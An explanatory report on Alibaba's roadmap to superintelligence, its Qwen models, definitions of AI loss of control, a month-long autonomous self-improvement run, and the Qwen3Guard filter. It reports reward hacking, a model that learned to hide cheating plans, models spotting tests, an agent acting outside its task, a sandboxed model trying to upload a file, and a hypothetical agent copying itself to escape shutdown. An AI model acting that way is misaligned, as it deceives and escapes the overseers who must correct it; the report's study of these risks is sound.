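# Alibaba's superintelligence roadmap and its AI safety work

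## Alibaba, Qwen and what loss of control means

Alibaba Group is a Chinese technology company based in Hangzhou. It is China's biggest e-commerce company by market share, but it now spends heavily on artificial intelligence (AI) and on its cloud business, which rents computing power to other firms. Revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% from a year earlier to 60.97 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2026, a little over a fifth of the group's total, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth; profit up on investment gains*. Capital spending rose 60% to 50.48 billion yuan in the same quarter. Alibaba merged T-Head, its chip designer, into the cloud unit during the June quarter (Alibaba, 2026).

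Qwen, also known as Tongyi Qianwen, is Alibaba's family of AI models. It owes much of its reach to open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. When a developer releases them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer's servers and apps. Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, a November 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

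In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its top "Max" tier that outsiders could download, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* recounts. On 16 November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights closed, though it promised smaller versions of the series soon. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and accepts text, images and video. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives Alibaba's own figures, which show the model competing with the best American models on some tasks and trailing them on others. It scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 48.5, behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 67.2.

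Alibaba's primary goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level general cognitive ability. Since September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described a three-stage path that leads past AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that surpasses humans and can improve itself. Like every chatbot company, Alibaba has to worry about what its models say and what its customers do with them, but on this path it also has to worry about keeping control of the systems themselves.

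### Agents, and how developers train them

The last of those worries grows with the move from chatbots to agents. Unlike a chatbot, which stops once it has produced an answer, an agent pursues a task over many steps by using tools, running code or operating software. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that came out of a conference of AI scientists from 11 countries, adds that an agent does this with little or no human oversight and may hand parts of the work to other agents.

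Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score. The Qwen team, which relies on this method, says Qwen3.8-Max's results rose steadily across dozens of benchmarks as the team added practice environments and computing time, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*.

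The weak point is the scoring rule, which only approximates what the developer wants. Training pushes the model towards whatever the rule rewards, and researchers call the result reward hacking. Song and colleagues cite a system that found flaws in how its programming work was scored and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. No user had asked for that, and the system had not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, since it did what its training had rewarded.

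The most common safeguard for chatbots is a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe so that the service can block the unsafe ones. It does not change the main model.

### Three kinds of risk

Content risk is harm from abusive, false, private or politically forbidden text that a model produces. Misuse risk is harm from people using a model for harmful ends, such as fraud or attacks on computer networks. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system whose behaviour departs from what they intended.

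The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides risks a little differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Experts wrote it with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, including China. Loss of control falls under malfunctions, next to everyday failures such as invented facts. Content risk has no heading of its own. Scam texts count as malicious use, false statements count as malfunctions, and text that a government forbids does not appear among the headings. That omission matters for a Chinese company because much of the safety work in China concerns such text.

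### What "loss of control" means

Chinese writing on AI has no settled definition of "loss of control", according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), an entry in a bilingual glossary from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In the entry, the military-law scholar Li Qiang starts from the ordinary Chinese word for control, which means steering a thing and keeping it within bounds, and treats loss of control as the absence of that. This gives the term two senses. Either a system stops working according to the rules or wishes that people have set for it, or people lose their ability to operate and manage the system.

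Li proposes a definition that covers both senses: an AI system fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Because either condition is enough, the definition is very wide and includes a translation program that garbles a contract. Li also borrows from China's AI Safety Governance Framework, the national guidance document, which describes extremists learning from a model how to build a bomb as a loss of control over weapons knowledge. In the three-way division above, that is misuse, and the model may contribute to the harm by obeying its user.

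The international definition is at the other extreme. Bengio and colleagues use loss of control to mean that AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", which is the most severe form of Li's second sense. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause it but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts nearly the same wording because it is narrow, and reserves the term for catastrophic cases that need their own kind of emergency response.

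Others find that too strict. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such incidents from public information, treats loss of control as a matter of degree, varying in severity and duration. It quotes a policy practitioner who called the concept "poorly defined to date", and acknowledges that a chatbot bypassing one of its guardrails technically qualifies. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, say that the literature seldom defines control itself. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control therefore exists at several levels, and that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one.

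Under the definition given earlier, people lose control when they can no longer direct, correct or stop a system that departs from their intentions. This requires both of Li's senses to hold. A garbled contract does not meet the definition, because somebody can correct the program. The loss need not be permanent or worldwide. If an engineering team cannot stop a stray program on its own servers for a day, it has lost control of that program for that day, even though the company still controls the building's power supply.

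*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats a distinction between active loss of control, in which a system works around human oversight, and passive loss, in which people hand important decisions to AI because their competitors do or because they trust it. A company that sells agents to thousands of businesses has reason to think about passive loss too, although hardly any technical safeguards address it.

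### Three invented cases

If a user asks a Qwen chatbot for a chemical weapon recipe, this is misuse, because the danger comes from the person. If the chatbot answers, it has done what the user wanted. A guard model that reads the request may well block it, but disguised requests sometimes get through. Song and colleagues mention a system that gave out bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a gap discovered only after its release. Either way, the operator still controls the model and can close the account, add the disguise to the filter or take the service offline.

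Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a local politician, and the chatbot invents a conviction for fraud. The user meant no harm, the model pursued no aim of its own, and the harm comes from the false claim itself. Li's wide definition would cover this, since nobody intended the chatbot to defame people, so it does little to distinguish content risk from loss of control. The company can still block the claim and retrain the model, and a court can order the company to pay. Content risk like this can do real damage without anyone losing control.

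The last case has no user. A company uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to repair software, rewarding it for each repair that passes a test. The agent starts running programs on neighbouring servers that no engineer requested and that have nothing to do with the repairs. Each command is one that a programmer might type on an ordinary day, so a guard model trained to spot insults or weapon recipes would not flag any of them.

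Whether the company has lost control depends on what happens next. If an alarm goes off and the engineers shut the programs down, the agent departed from their intentions but they kept control of it. If the agent has copied itself elsewhere, or restarts the programs faster than the engineers can find them, they have lost control. Li's entry ends with an analogy from international law that fits this case well. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as paying and equipping it, whereas "effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. By this analogy, the developer had overall control of the agent, because it built the agent and set its task, but not effective control, because it never ordered what the agent did that night.

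### Four questions for any safeguard

Companies tend to describe their safety work in broad words such as "trustworthy" or "responsible", which leave open which of these cases the work would help with. Four questions narrow it down:

1. Is the hazard the user or the system itself?
2. Does the safeguard look at words or at actions?
3. Would it hold if the model did not cooperate?
4. Does a bad result stop or delay anything?

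The defaming chatbot shows that the source of the hazard cannot settle the matter alone. The system is the hazard in that case, yet a text filter and a correction deal with it. An agent that can run code does harm through its actions, so a safeguard has to monitor its commands, network traffic and use of machines to catch it. A filter that reads only the conversation may receive a polite progress report while the agent is doing something else.

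Cooperation is less obvious, because most safeguards assume it without saying so. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests works for as long as the model behaves as it did in training, whereas a locked-down network, if it is secure, works however the model behaves. Song and colleagues report that when one developer trained a system not to form plans for cheating, it learned to hide the plans and kept cheating. Tests have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so a good test result may be a poor guide to what the same model does after release.

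Even an excellent safety test can have no effect on a developer's decisions. Song and colleagues describe risk thresholds that require a specific action once a system crosses them, for instance when tests show that it could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks. Several developers have written such rules into frontier safety frameworks, published documents that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or a halt. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Without such a rule, whether a bad score delays a release depends on who is making the decision.

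A filter against weapon recipes is well worth having, even if it checks only text and guards only against dangerous users. But it isn't evidence that the developer could stop a runaway agent.

### Why the lines blur

A guard model sits outside the model it checks, so it does not depend on that model's good behaviour. Its design does not limit it to chat, and a developer could train one to read an agent's commands. Song and colleagues observe that whether an external filter belongs to the system's design or to the control of the system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Li's glossary entry lists input and output filters among the measures against loss of control, which is fair if the filter checks for the right things and not only for forbidden text.

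Alignment training, which shapes a model towards intended behaviour, goals and values, is just as hard to classify. The same training can teach a model to refuse to help a poisoner and to stay within its instructions. But developers can check only the model's behaviour, because scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, as Song and colleagues admit.

Limits on access and ability also fall into more than one category. A developer cannot recall open weights, and users can remove their safeguards and run them unmonitored. Whatever Alibaba's reason for keeping Qwen4-Max on its own servers, doing so lets it cut off abusive customers and switch the model off. Keeping weights closed does not, however, stop an agent from misbehaving in training, before release. Stan reports that Alibaba also removed training data that would improve Qwen4-Max's skill at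 cyberattacks, but kept data on finding and fixing software flaws. This most obviously guards against malicious users, but an agent that is bad at breaking into computers is also easier to contain, and Song and colleagues count cyberattack skill among the abilities with which a system could undermine human control.

Real incidents can be as hard to classify as safeguards. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The hazard came from a person if somebody had planted that behaviour, but from the system itself if the behaviour was left over from training. In the second case, the hazard took the form of an action that a filter for harmful text would not be expected to catch.

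## Eddie Wu's three stages and what Alibaba has built towards them

Eddie Wu set out the three stages on 24 September 2025 at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual technology event in Hangzhou. Wu is one of Alibaba's founders and runs both the group and its cloud unit. According to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he said that AGI now seemed inevitable and would be only a beginning. He expected AGI to free people from 80% of their routine work, and ASI to solve open problems in medicine, materials, energy and climate.

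In the original Chinese, the stages are called "learn from people", "assist people" and "surpass people", according to 李 (2025) in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

### Stage one: learning from people

Wu called the first stage the "emergence of intelligence". The internet had turned nearly all of humanity's written knowledge into data, and models trained on that data learned to hold a conversation, work out what a person wants and reason through several steps. As evidence of this progress, he cited AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

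A model that learns from everything people have written learns recipes for poison along with mathematics, and no engineer chooses each thing it learns. The control question at this stage is whether the developer can direct how the model uses what it has learned. This problem is fairly mild because a chatbot's output is text, which someone usually has to read and act on before it does harm, and a guard model can screen it first.

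### Stage two: acting for people

Wu said AI was in the second stage, "autonomous action", in which people set a goal and the model breaks it into steps, carries them out with software or physical devices, and builds new tools where needed. He admitted that agents in 2025 mostly did short, standardised jobs. He thought better coding would change that, since an agent that can program can make whatever tool it lacks. He also thought there might one day be more agents and robots than people.

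Wu's example of good collaboration is a programmer who gives a single instruction and has a finished system the next morning. The programmer chose the goal but never saw the commands the agent ran overnight, so it is unclear whether anyone would notice a wrong step in time to stop it. Agents do sometimes stray in such conditions. For example, ROME, an agent that Alibaba researchers were training, acted outside its task.

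Alibaba has since had a model work unattended for much longer than one night. In May 2026 the Qwen team had its new model, Qwen3.7-Max, speed up a piece of code that does one of a language model's central calculations. The code ran on a T-Head chip that was not covered in the model's training, and the team gave it no documentation for the hardware. Over 35 hours the model ran 432 tests, fixed its own errors and made the code ten times as fast on average, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours*.

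Qwen3.8-Max, the next flagship, spent 16 days that summer building a command-line program. It turned user requests into tasks, assigned them to itself, then wrote and tested the code. By 30 July it had made 265 saved changes without human involvement, The Decoder reported, based on the team's account. If that description is complete, users could give the model work without an engineer first reviewing their requests.

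### Stage three: surpassing people

The last stage is "self-iteration", and Wu named two conditions for it.

The first is raw data from the physical world. He argued that AI has advanced fastest in writing, mathematics and coding because people created those subjects and expressed them in text, so a model can access all the relevant information. In other fields, it mostly gets people's summaries. He gave the example of a car company's chief executive, who plans next year's car from customer surveys and internal meetings. An AI with access to all the underlying data about the vehicle could, he said, design a far better one. He compared this to self-driving cars, whose engineers moved from writing rules to letting the system learn directly from its sensors.

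The second condition is self-learning. Models would build their own training infrastructure, improve the data pipelines that collect, clean and select what they learn from, and upgrade their own architectures (the arrangement of calculations inside a model). They would also keep learning while in use, as each interaction slightly adjusted their parameters. Wu expected an early form of ASI to emerge from countless such cycles, after which technology would advance unimaginably fast.

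Today a developer who dislikes a model's behaviour changes the training data, retrains the model and tests it again. In Wu's third stage, the model itself does much of this work, which raises the questions of who decides whether a new version is acceptable and whether anyone could go back to the previous one. His description doesn't rule out an engineer approving each new version, but he did not mention one.

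Learning in use makes safety tests go out of date, because the model's parameters change with every conversation after the test. Wu also wanted models to run and update themselves on every kind of device, where Alibaba could not simply switch them off as it can on its own servers.

Wu said the purpose of raw data is to let AI find patterns beyond human cognition, but this also makes the AI's work harder to check. An engineer can check a car design if she understands the reasons for it, but if she can't understand them, she has to build the car and judge the design by how it performs.

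### The place of risk in the speech

The transcript contains no passage on safety, misuse, oversight or control, though two asides come close. Wu complained that the usual way of running models today, where customers send requests to a company's servers, does not protect privacy well enough. He also predicted that future models would "correct biases" as they improved themselves, though by "biases" he may only have meant errors.

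Near the end he did ask how people will live with intelligence greater than their own, and answered that he was optimistic. The rest of the passage is about work. He said every household, factory and company would have agents and robots running around the clock, each person might have the equivalent of 100 graphics processors (the chips that run AI models) working for them, and ten hours of labour might produce ten or a hundred times as much as before.

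Wu compared ASI to electricity, which he called a lever for physical strength. The comparison suits the second stage, in which people define the goals, but it fits the third badly because Wu had defined ASI by its ability to redesign itself, which a lever cannot do. He also argued that every technological revolution that raised productivity created new demands. That is a reason to expect that people will still have things to do, but it has no bearing on whether they could stop a system that had gone wrong.

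The newsletter essay *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025) includes a second, shorter English version of the speech, which has nothing on safety either.

### The money, and the speech at Wuzhen

Wu tied the roadmap to a plan to spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on AI infrastructure over three years, and promised to spend more after that. He expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

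Wu had explained the 380 billion yuan to analysts before the speech, on an earnings call on 29 August, as 李 reported in *吴泳铭:投入建设AI+云科技平台和大消费平台,阿里未来三年再创业*. By then Alibaba had spent more than 100 billion yuan on AI infrastructure and product development in four quarters, and 38.6 billion of capital spending on AI and cloud in the latest quarter. Wu gave a commercial reason on the call, that AI combined with cloud computing was the technology industry's biggest opportunity of the next ten years.

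On 7 November 2025 Wu repeated the three stages at the World Internet Conference, a state-backed event in Wuzhen, and again linked them to the need for vast computing power. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives the stages slightly different names: emergence of intelligence, AGI and ASI. It reports that the industry is entering the second stage and that AGI is already a reality. In September, Wu's second stage had been autonomous action, and AGI was still something to achieve. The report is mostly paraphrase, so the reporter may have merged the two ideas. If the words are Wu's, within six weeks he had gone from describing AGI as a goal to describing it as a reality.

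### The September 2026 conference

Wu returned to the Apsara stage on 22 September 2026 with a new measure, the total volume of "machine thinking". He said it was under 3% of all human thinking and would one day be more than a thousand times as large as human thinking. Machines would then do 99.9% of the world's thinking, according to *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026), a report in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. The 99.9% restates the thousandfold claim, since 1,000 parts in 1,001 is 99.9%. Machine thinking would have to grow more than 33,000 times to go from 3% of human thinking to a thousand times as much. None of the reports explains how Wu measured thinking, so the numbers are best read as a statement of ambition.

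Alibaba's press release, which appears in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), gives firmer plans. Qwen 4 was in training, and the later Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series would grow to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, two to four times the size of Qwen3.8-Max. The larger models are meant to handle longer and more complex tasks and to move towards ASI, according to 李's article for the Chinese technology site DoNews, *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (2026).

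Alibaba Cloud wants to run more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. T-Head announced a new chip, the Zhenwu V900, with three times the performance of its predecessor, and a server design that can join up to 500,000 chips in one cluster. The V900 is due to enter mass production in early 2027. Wu said shortages in the data-centre supply chain were holding back the growth of computing power, according to a report in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, *雲棲大會杭州開幕 阿里國產晶片真武V900 料明年首季量產* (2026).

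Qwen4-Max followed in November. According to company figures reported by Singh (2026) in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*, it has no more parameters than Qwen3.8-Max and uses fewer of them, 71 billion, for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the jump in size is still to come.

Wu set two conditions for the third stage, raw data from the physical world and self-learning, and Alibaba has reported far less on the first. On the day of the 2025 speech, it announced that it would add Nvidia's robotics software to its AI platform so that customers could generate artificial training data and train robots in simulation. At the 2026 conference it launched Happyworld Arena, a benchmark for world models, which predict how a scene or place will change. These are reasonable steps towards robots, but a simulator contains only what its makers knew to put in,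 so its data is second-hand in the sense that Wu complained about.

### The self-improvement run

Wu now named recursive self-improvement as the specific route to superintelligence, according to 李's DoNews article. He described a model that finds its own weaknesses from real feedback, designs experiments, builds data, evaluates the results and starts again. Alibaba said it had set Qwen3.8-Max to do this for its own training. The company's account gives four steps:

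1. The model builds a training pipeline, the chain of programs that turns data into an updated model.
2. It constructs training data and checks it.
3. It designs experiments and runs them.
4. It looks for faults in what came out and goes round again.

This went on for more than a month and produced 33 "effective" cycles, about one a day, with "zero participation" by people, according to IT之家's *阿里 Qwen4 和下代视频模型训练中，Qwen4.5 后模型将扩展至 5-10T 参数* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report from the conference. The word "effective" suggests that there were also unproductive cycles. An updated Qwen3.8-Max then scored 45 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 40.

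Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, runs models through many tests and combines the results into a single index. The index measures how capable the finished model is, not how good it is at AI research, which is what a claim of self-improvement is about. The figure of 33 is the number of cycles and doesn't show how much each one added.

Alibaba credits the five points to self-improvement and post-training together, and has not said how much each contributed. Post-training is the later stage of training, when developers improve particular skills and shape the model's behaviour. On 2 September Alibaba had released a new version of Qwen3.8-Max with extra post-training for coding, according to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026). That may be the version that scored 45, though the press release refers only to "the updated Qwen3.8-Max". A fair test would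 have compared the loop with engineers improving a second copy of the model in the usual way, for the same month and with the same computing power. Alibaba described no such comparison, so it is unclear whether the loop did better or worse than ordinary engineering.

It is also unclear how "recursive" the process was, because Alibaba did not say whether each improved version ran the next cycle. If the original Qwen3.8-Max ran all 33 cycles, it was improving a copy of itself much as a human engineer would, and the gains would tend to flatten out as the easy improvements ran out. If each improved version ran the next cycle, each gain could make the next one easier to find, and people could lose track of the process much sooner.

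It is also unclear what the model was optimizing for. The press release refers to "empirical feedback". If that feedback came from tests similar to those in the index, training towards them could have raised the score more than general ability, which would be a mild form of reward hacking.

IT之家 placed the new version in the first tier alongside the strongest Claude and GPT models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis's own table of 7 September, in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, with 53 points. If Alibaba's figure comes from the same version of the index, its model is still eight points behind, which is more than it gained.

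Artificial Analysis and any customer can test the released model, but they can't tell from a score what produced it. Alibaba is the only source for what happened during the month, and IT之家 and DoNews repeat the company's account in nearly identical words.

### Who was watching

Alibaba said almost nothing about human supervision beyond "zero participation". People chose the starting model, allotted the computers and decided to publish the result, so the phrase must refer to what happened in between. Alibaba did not give the details that matter for safeguards, including whether engineers read the logs, whether the model could reach the internet, what would have made the engineers halt the run, and who examined the new version before customers received it. Some other developers treat automated AI research as a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards, but Alibaba presented it as a product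 achievement.

Alibaba chose to advertise the run's "zero participation", but the missing details may have innocent explanations. A trade conference press release would not normally include a security plan, and engineers would normally monitor the extensive infrastructure that a run like this needs.

Alibaba made one earlier disclosure about supervision, in May. The Qwen team used Qwen3.7-Max to monitor the model's own training, The Decoder reported. Over more than 80 hours, it made over 10,000 checks on training runs for software-engineering tasks, looking for signs of reward hacking. Of the measures in this section, this one comes closest to addressing loss of control, because it looks for a system departing from what its developers wanted during training, before anyone outside can use the model.

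The monitoring's weakness is that the model was checking itself. A model that has learned to treat a loophole as a normal way to finish a job may not recognize it as a problem, and if the model had a reason to hide the loophole, the monitoring would fail completely. Checks by a second, unrelated model, or by people on a sample of the work, would partly address this. Alibaba has not said whether the same monitoring ran during the month-long loop in 2026, when the model was also making the training data.

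*인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?*, an article in the South Korean newspaper 경향신문, describes a review of 1,250 papers on AI self-improvement by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and the Illinois Institute of Technology. They found that self-improvement works only to a limited extent, in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A model that grades its own work can keep reinforcing wrong answers it is confident about. This is a reason to keep people involved, and to doubt that self-improvement without them would get very far.

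The same article reports the complaint that companies use "recursive self-improvement" as a marketing term, without a common standard, and sometimes apply it to ordinary automated coding. The critics say that current systems improve towards goals and tests that people have set. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a book on superintelligence, points out that current systems still cannot learn continuously, and says recursive self-improvement is only beginning.

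That description fits Alibaba's run quite well. The model did two of the tasks that Wu listed under self-learning, building training pipelines and preparing data. Alibaba did not credit it with a new architecture in the announcement. Wu had imagined a model that learned from every interaction, but this one went through a month of experiments, after which Alibaba had an updated model to release. This is impressive automated engineering if the account is accurate, and it is an early form of what Wu called the third stage, though it is far from a system that people could no longer stop.

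### The chip experiment and other runs

In the chip-design experiment, Qwen3.8-Max started from the written specification of a real bus module, the part of a chip that carries data between its other parts. It worked through the whole design process, from writing and checking the logic to laying out the physical circuit, running for more than 60 hours and calling chip-design software over 10,000 times. Alibaba said the result was good enough for production and took up 42% less area with no loss of performance.

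Circuit size is a sensible measure because smaller circuits are cheaper and leave room for others. But Alibaba did not say whether the 42% reduction is relative to an engineer's design, an existing product or the model's own first attempt, which would be by far the easiest to beat. In an August experiment with a known starting point, the same model cut an encryption circuit from 8,298 logic gates to 678, but it began with a working design that The Decoder called bloated.

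In a separate test more directly relevant to self-improvement, Qwen3.8-Max adapted the software that runs Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sister model, to a new T-Head chip it had not encountered before. This increased the amount of work each copy could do by 96%. Better chips and faster software leave more computing power for the next round of training. Alibaba designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and trains its own models, so it can use gains in one to speed up the others, and it now has a model working on all three. Qwen4-Max also schedules computing jobs on the cloud, according to Singh.

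The Qwen team has also shown the model doing more ordinary AI research. In August the team gave Qwen3.8-Max a published paper on how to select training data, with no starter code. Over about five days the model reproduced the paper's six main results, tried 18 ideas of its own, and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a mathematics test. This result is easier to judge than the September run because the paper and the test are public, so other researchers could repeat it.

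### What Alibaba's leaders have said about risk

Wu's 2026 speech addressed the relation between people and machines more directly than his first. He said that machine intelligence does not replace human intelligence, and that helping people to program or write reports is only its elementary stage. He argued that earlier machines had enlarged human life, since painting survived the camera and became more inventive, and people developed sports once factories had taken over hard physical labour. He said machines would do the heavy work and leave people their time, creativity and feeling for beautiful things.

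This responds to people who fear for their jobs or their sense of purpose. The prediction that machines will do 99.9% of the thinking also raises the possibility of passive loss of control, where people hand their decisions to AI. Unlike a camera, a system that does nearly all of a company's thinking might decide what its owner should do next. Wu did not say which decisions people should keep.

He mentioned alignment once, when he said that models need to understand sounds, images, facial expressions and movements as people do, and to align with human culture, aesthetics and values. He was arguing for models that work with sound and pictures as well as text, and alignment there means that the system behaves in ways people find natural. Safety researchers use the word more strictly, to mean that the system pursues what people intend even when it could do otherwise.

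Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, told the same conference that AI had to move from technological breakthroughs to value creation, and he praised Alibaba's control of the whole chain from chips to agents, according to IT之家's *阿里吴泳铭：全力投入 AI 基础设施建设* (2026). On 3 November he gave a short speech at the 2026 conference in Wuzhen, where China's premier, Li Qiang, also spoke. *李強烏鎮峰會提AI治理提倡議 反對構建「數位鐵幕」* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, does not record what Tsai said. It reports that Li said safety defences must grow stronger as innovation speeds up, people must always keep the leading role, and countries should prevent technology from getting out of control or being misused. Li has therefore raised loss of control in public more plainly than Alibaba's chief executive did in either of his Apsara speeches.

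Alibaba's technical staff have been more specific. Their statements come mostly with product launches and concern misuse by users. When Qwen4-Max came out, the company said it had added security checks to the model's software engineering training and used special data to strengthen protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its internal evaluations had found no evidence that the model could greatly increase users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, a Vietnamese report. The watchdog experiment from May is the exception to this focus on misuse, and the team presented it as a way to get better training results.

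At the 2026 conference, Zheng Bo, a technical vice-president at Alibaba, said he expected a single model to handle every kind of input within three years. American executives were then arguing about the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower development of the most advanced systems so that people could deal with the risks, and 聯合新聞網's *與輝達競爭！阿里發布號稱性能最強AI晶片「真武V900」* (2026) contrasted Alibaba's expansion with his appeal. Wu said that the path to ASI was becoming clearer and that Alibaba would keep investing.

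### A belief or a sales pitch

How much weight to put on the third stage depends partly on whether Wu believes in superintelligence. If Alibaba expects to build self-improving AI, it needs a plan for controlling that AI, but if it is using the idea to sell computing power, it mainly needs to control the agents it sells.

Part of the case for taking Wu at his word is that such talk was unusual for him, for Alibaba and for Chinese technology companies. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, afraw describes Chinese technologists as practical people who talk constantly about AGI without believing in it. She calls Wu's speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted ASI. Wu was known for his reserve and seldom spoke in public. Alibaba had avoided grand visions since 2020, when its founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators and the stock-market listing of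 its affiliate Ant collapsed. Talk of surpassing humanity therefore carried some risk for the company, which hardly needed it to sell web hosting. She also has doubts, and describes Wu as a beginner at playing the Silicon Valley prophet, with much of his rhetoric borrowed from there.

The self-improvement run is better evidence that Alibaba takes the third stage seriously than the speech is. Alibaba gave its flagship model a month of computing time to work on its own training. But the run also offered the prospect of cheaper and better models for customers, so it would have made sense even to a manager who didn't believe in ASI.

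The structure of Wu's 2025 speech supports a commercial reading of the roadmap. After describing the three stages, he offered two "judgments", that large models will be the next operating system and that a "super AI cloud" will be the next computer. He predicted that only five or six such clouds would exist worldwide and presented Alibaba Cloud as a candidate. He also described tokens, the units in which AI companies bill their customers, as the electricity of the future. Each stage of the roadmap uses more tokens than the last, because an agent that works all night needs far more computing than a chatbot that answers a question, and a model that trains itself needs even more.

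Several analysts read him this way. Forrester, a market research firm that attended the 2025 conference, considered ASI possibly distant and the cloud strategy practical. After the 2026 speech, 杨's *阿里吴泳铭：未来机器思考总量将达到人类的1000倍以上* (2026), published in a Chinese business daily, said Wu was signalling long-term investment to shareholders, who would have to accept lower profits for now in the hope of a higher valuation. 李's DoNews article took the thousandfold growth in machine thinking as close to a forecast of the AI market. 钛媒体's *阿里的蒸汽机时代* compared machine thinking to horsepower and saw it as replacing gross merchandise volume, the value of goods sold on Alibaba's shopping sites, as the company's measure of itself.

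Alibaba had a business case for the 380 billion yuan before it had a roadmap to superintelligence. It raised about $10.2 billion by selling new shares in Hong Kong in August 2026, a month before the conference, and planned to list T-Head on the stock market. According to am730, Wu told the conference that new computing capacity directly drove the cloud unit's revenue.

Wu's promise of openness has shifted in the same direction. In 2025 he said that Alibaba had chosen to make Qwen open and wanted it to become the Android of the AI era. Yet Qwen3-Max, the flagship model released the same day, was available only through Alibaba's cloud, as were Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026 and Qwen4-Max in November. Qwen3.8-Max is the only exception so far. Small open models attract developers, who usually have to pay Alibaba to use its best one.

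These readings are compatible, but the commercial one explains more of the record, including the size and timing of the investment, the emphasis on tokens, and the habit of announcing autonomous runs as product features. It does not explain the third stage well, since Wu could have sold just as much cloud capacity with only the first two. He probably believes in some version of ASI, thinks it is good for business, and has not had to choose between the belief and the business.

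Much of the control problem remains even if Wu's talk of superintelligence is only a sales pitch. Customers who rent agents to work overnight still need someone to notice when one goes wrong. A model that spends a month rewriting its own training pipeline also needs supervision, even if the goal is only a five-point gain on an index.

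## Qwen3Guard and the filtering of harmful text

The Qwen team released its own guard model, Qwen3Guard, as open weights in 2025. The Gen version classifies a whole prompt or answer, and the Stream version scores each token of an answer as the chatbot produces it. Both come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (0.6B, 4B and 8B) and cover 119 languages and dialects.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier guards on two points. Those guards labeled text only as safe or unsafe, although a news site and a children's game would draw that line in different places. They also needed the complete answer before they could check it. Because chatbots show text as they write it, a user could read something harmful before the guard had checked it.

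### What the guard looks for

The safety policy has nine categories:

- **Violent:** instructions for violence, including making or obtaining weapons, and depictions of it.
- **Non-violent illegal acts:** guidance on crimes such as hacking, theft or making drugs.
- **Sexual content or sexual acts:** sexual descriptions or images of people, including illegal acts.
- **Personally identifiable information:** unauthorised disclosure of details such as addresses, medical records or passwords.
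- **Suicide and self-harm:** encouragement of self-harm or methods for it.
- **Unethical acts:** bias, hate speech, insults, threats, defamation, extremism and other immoral content.
- **Politically sensitive topics:** deliberate and demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public.
- **Copyright violation:** unauthorised copying of protected works.
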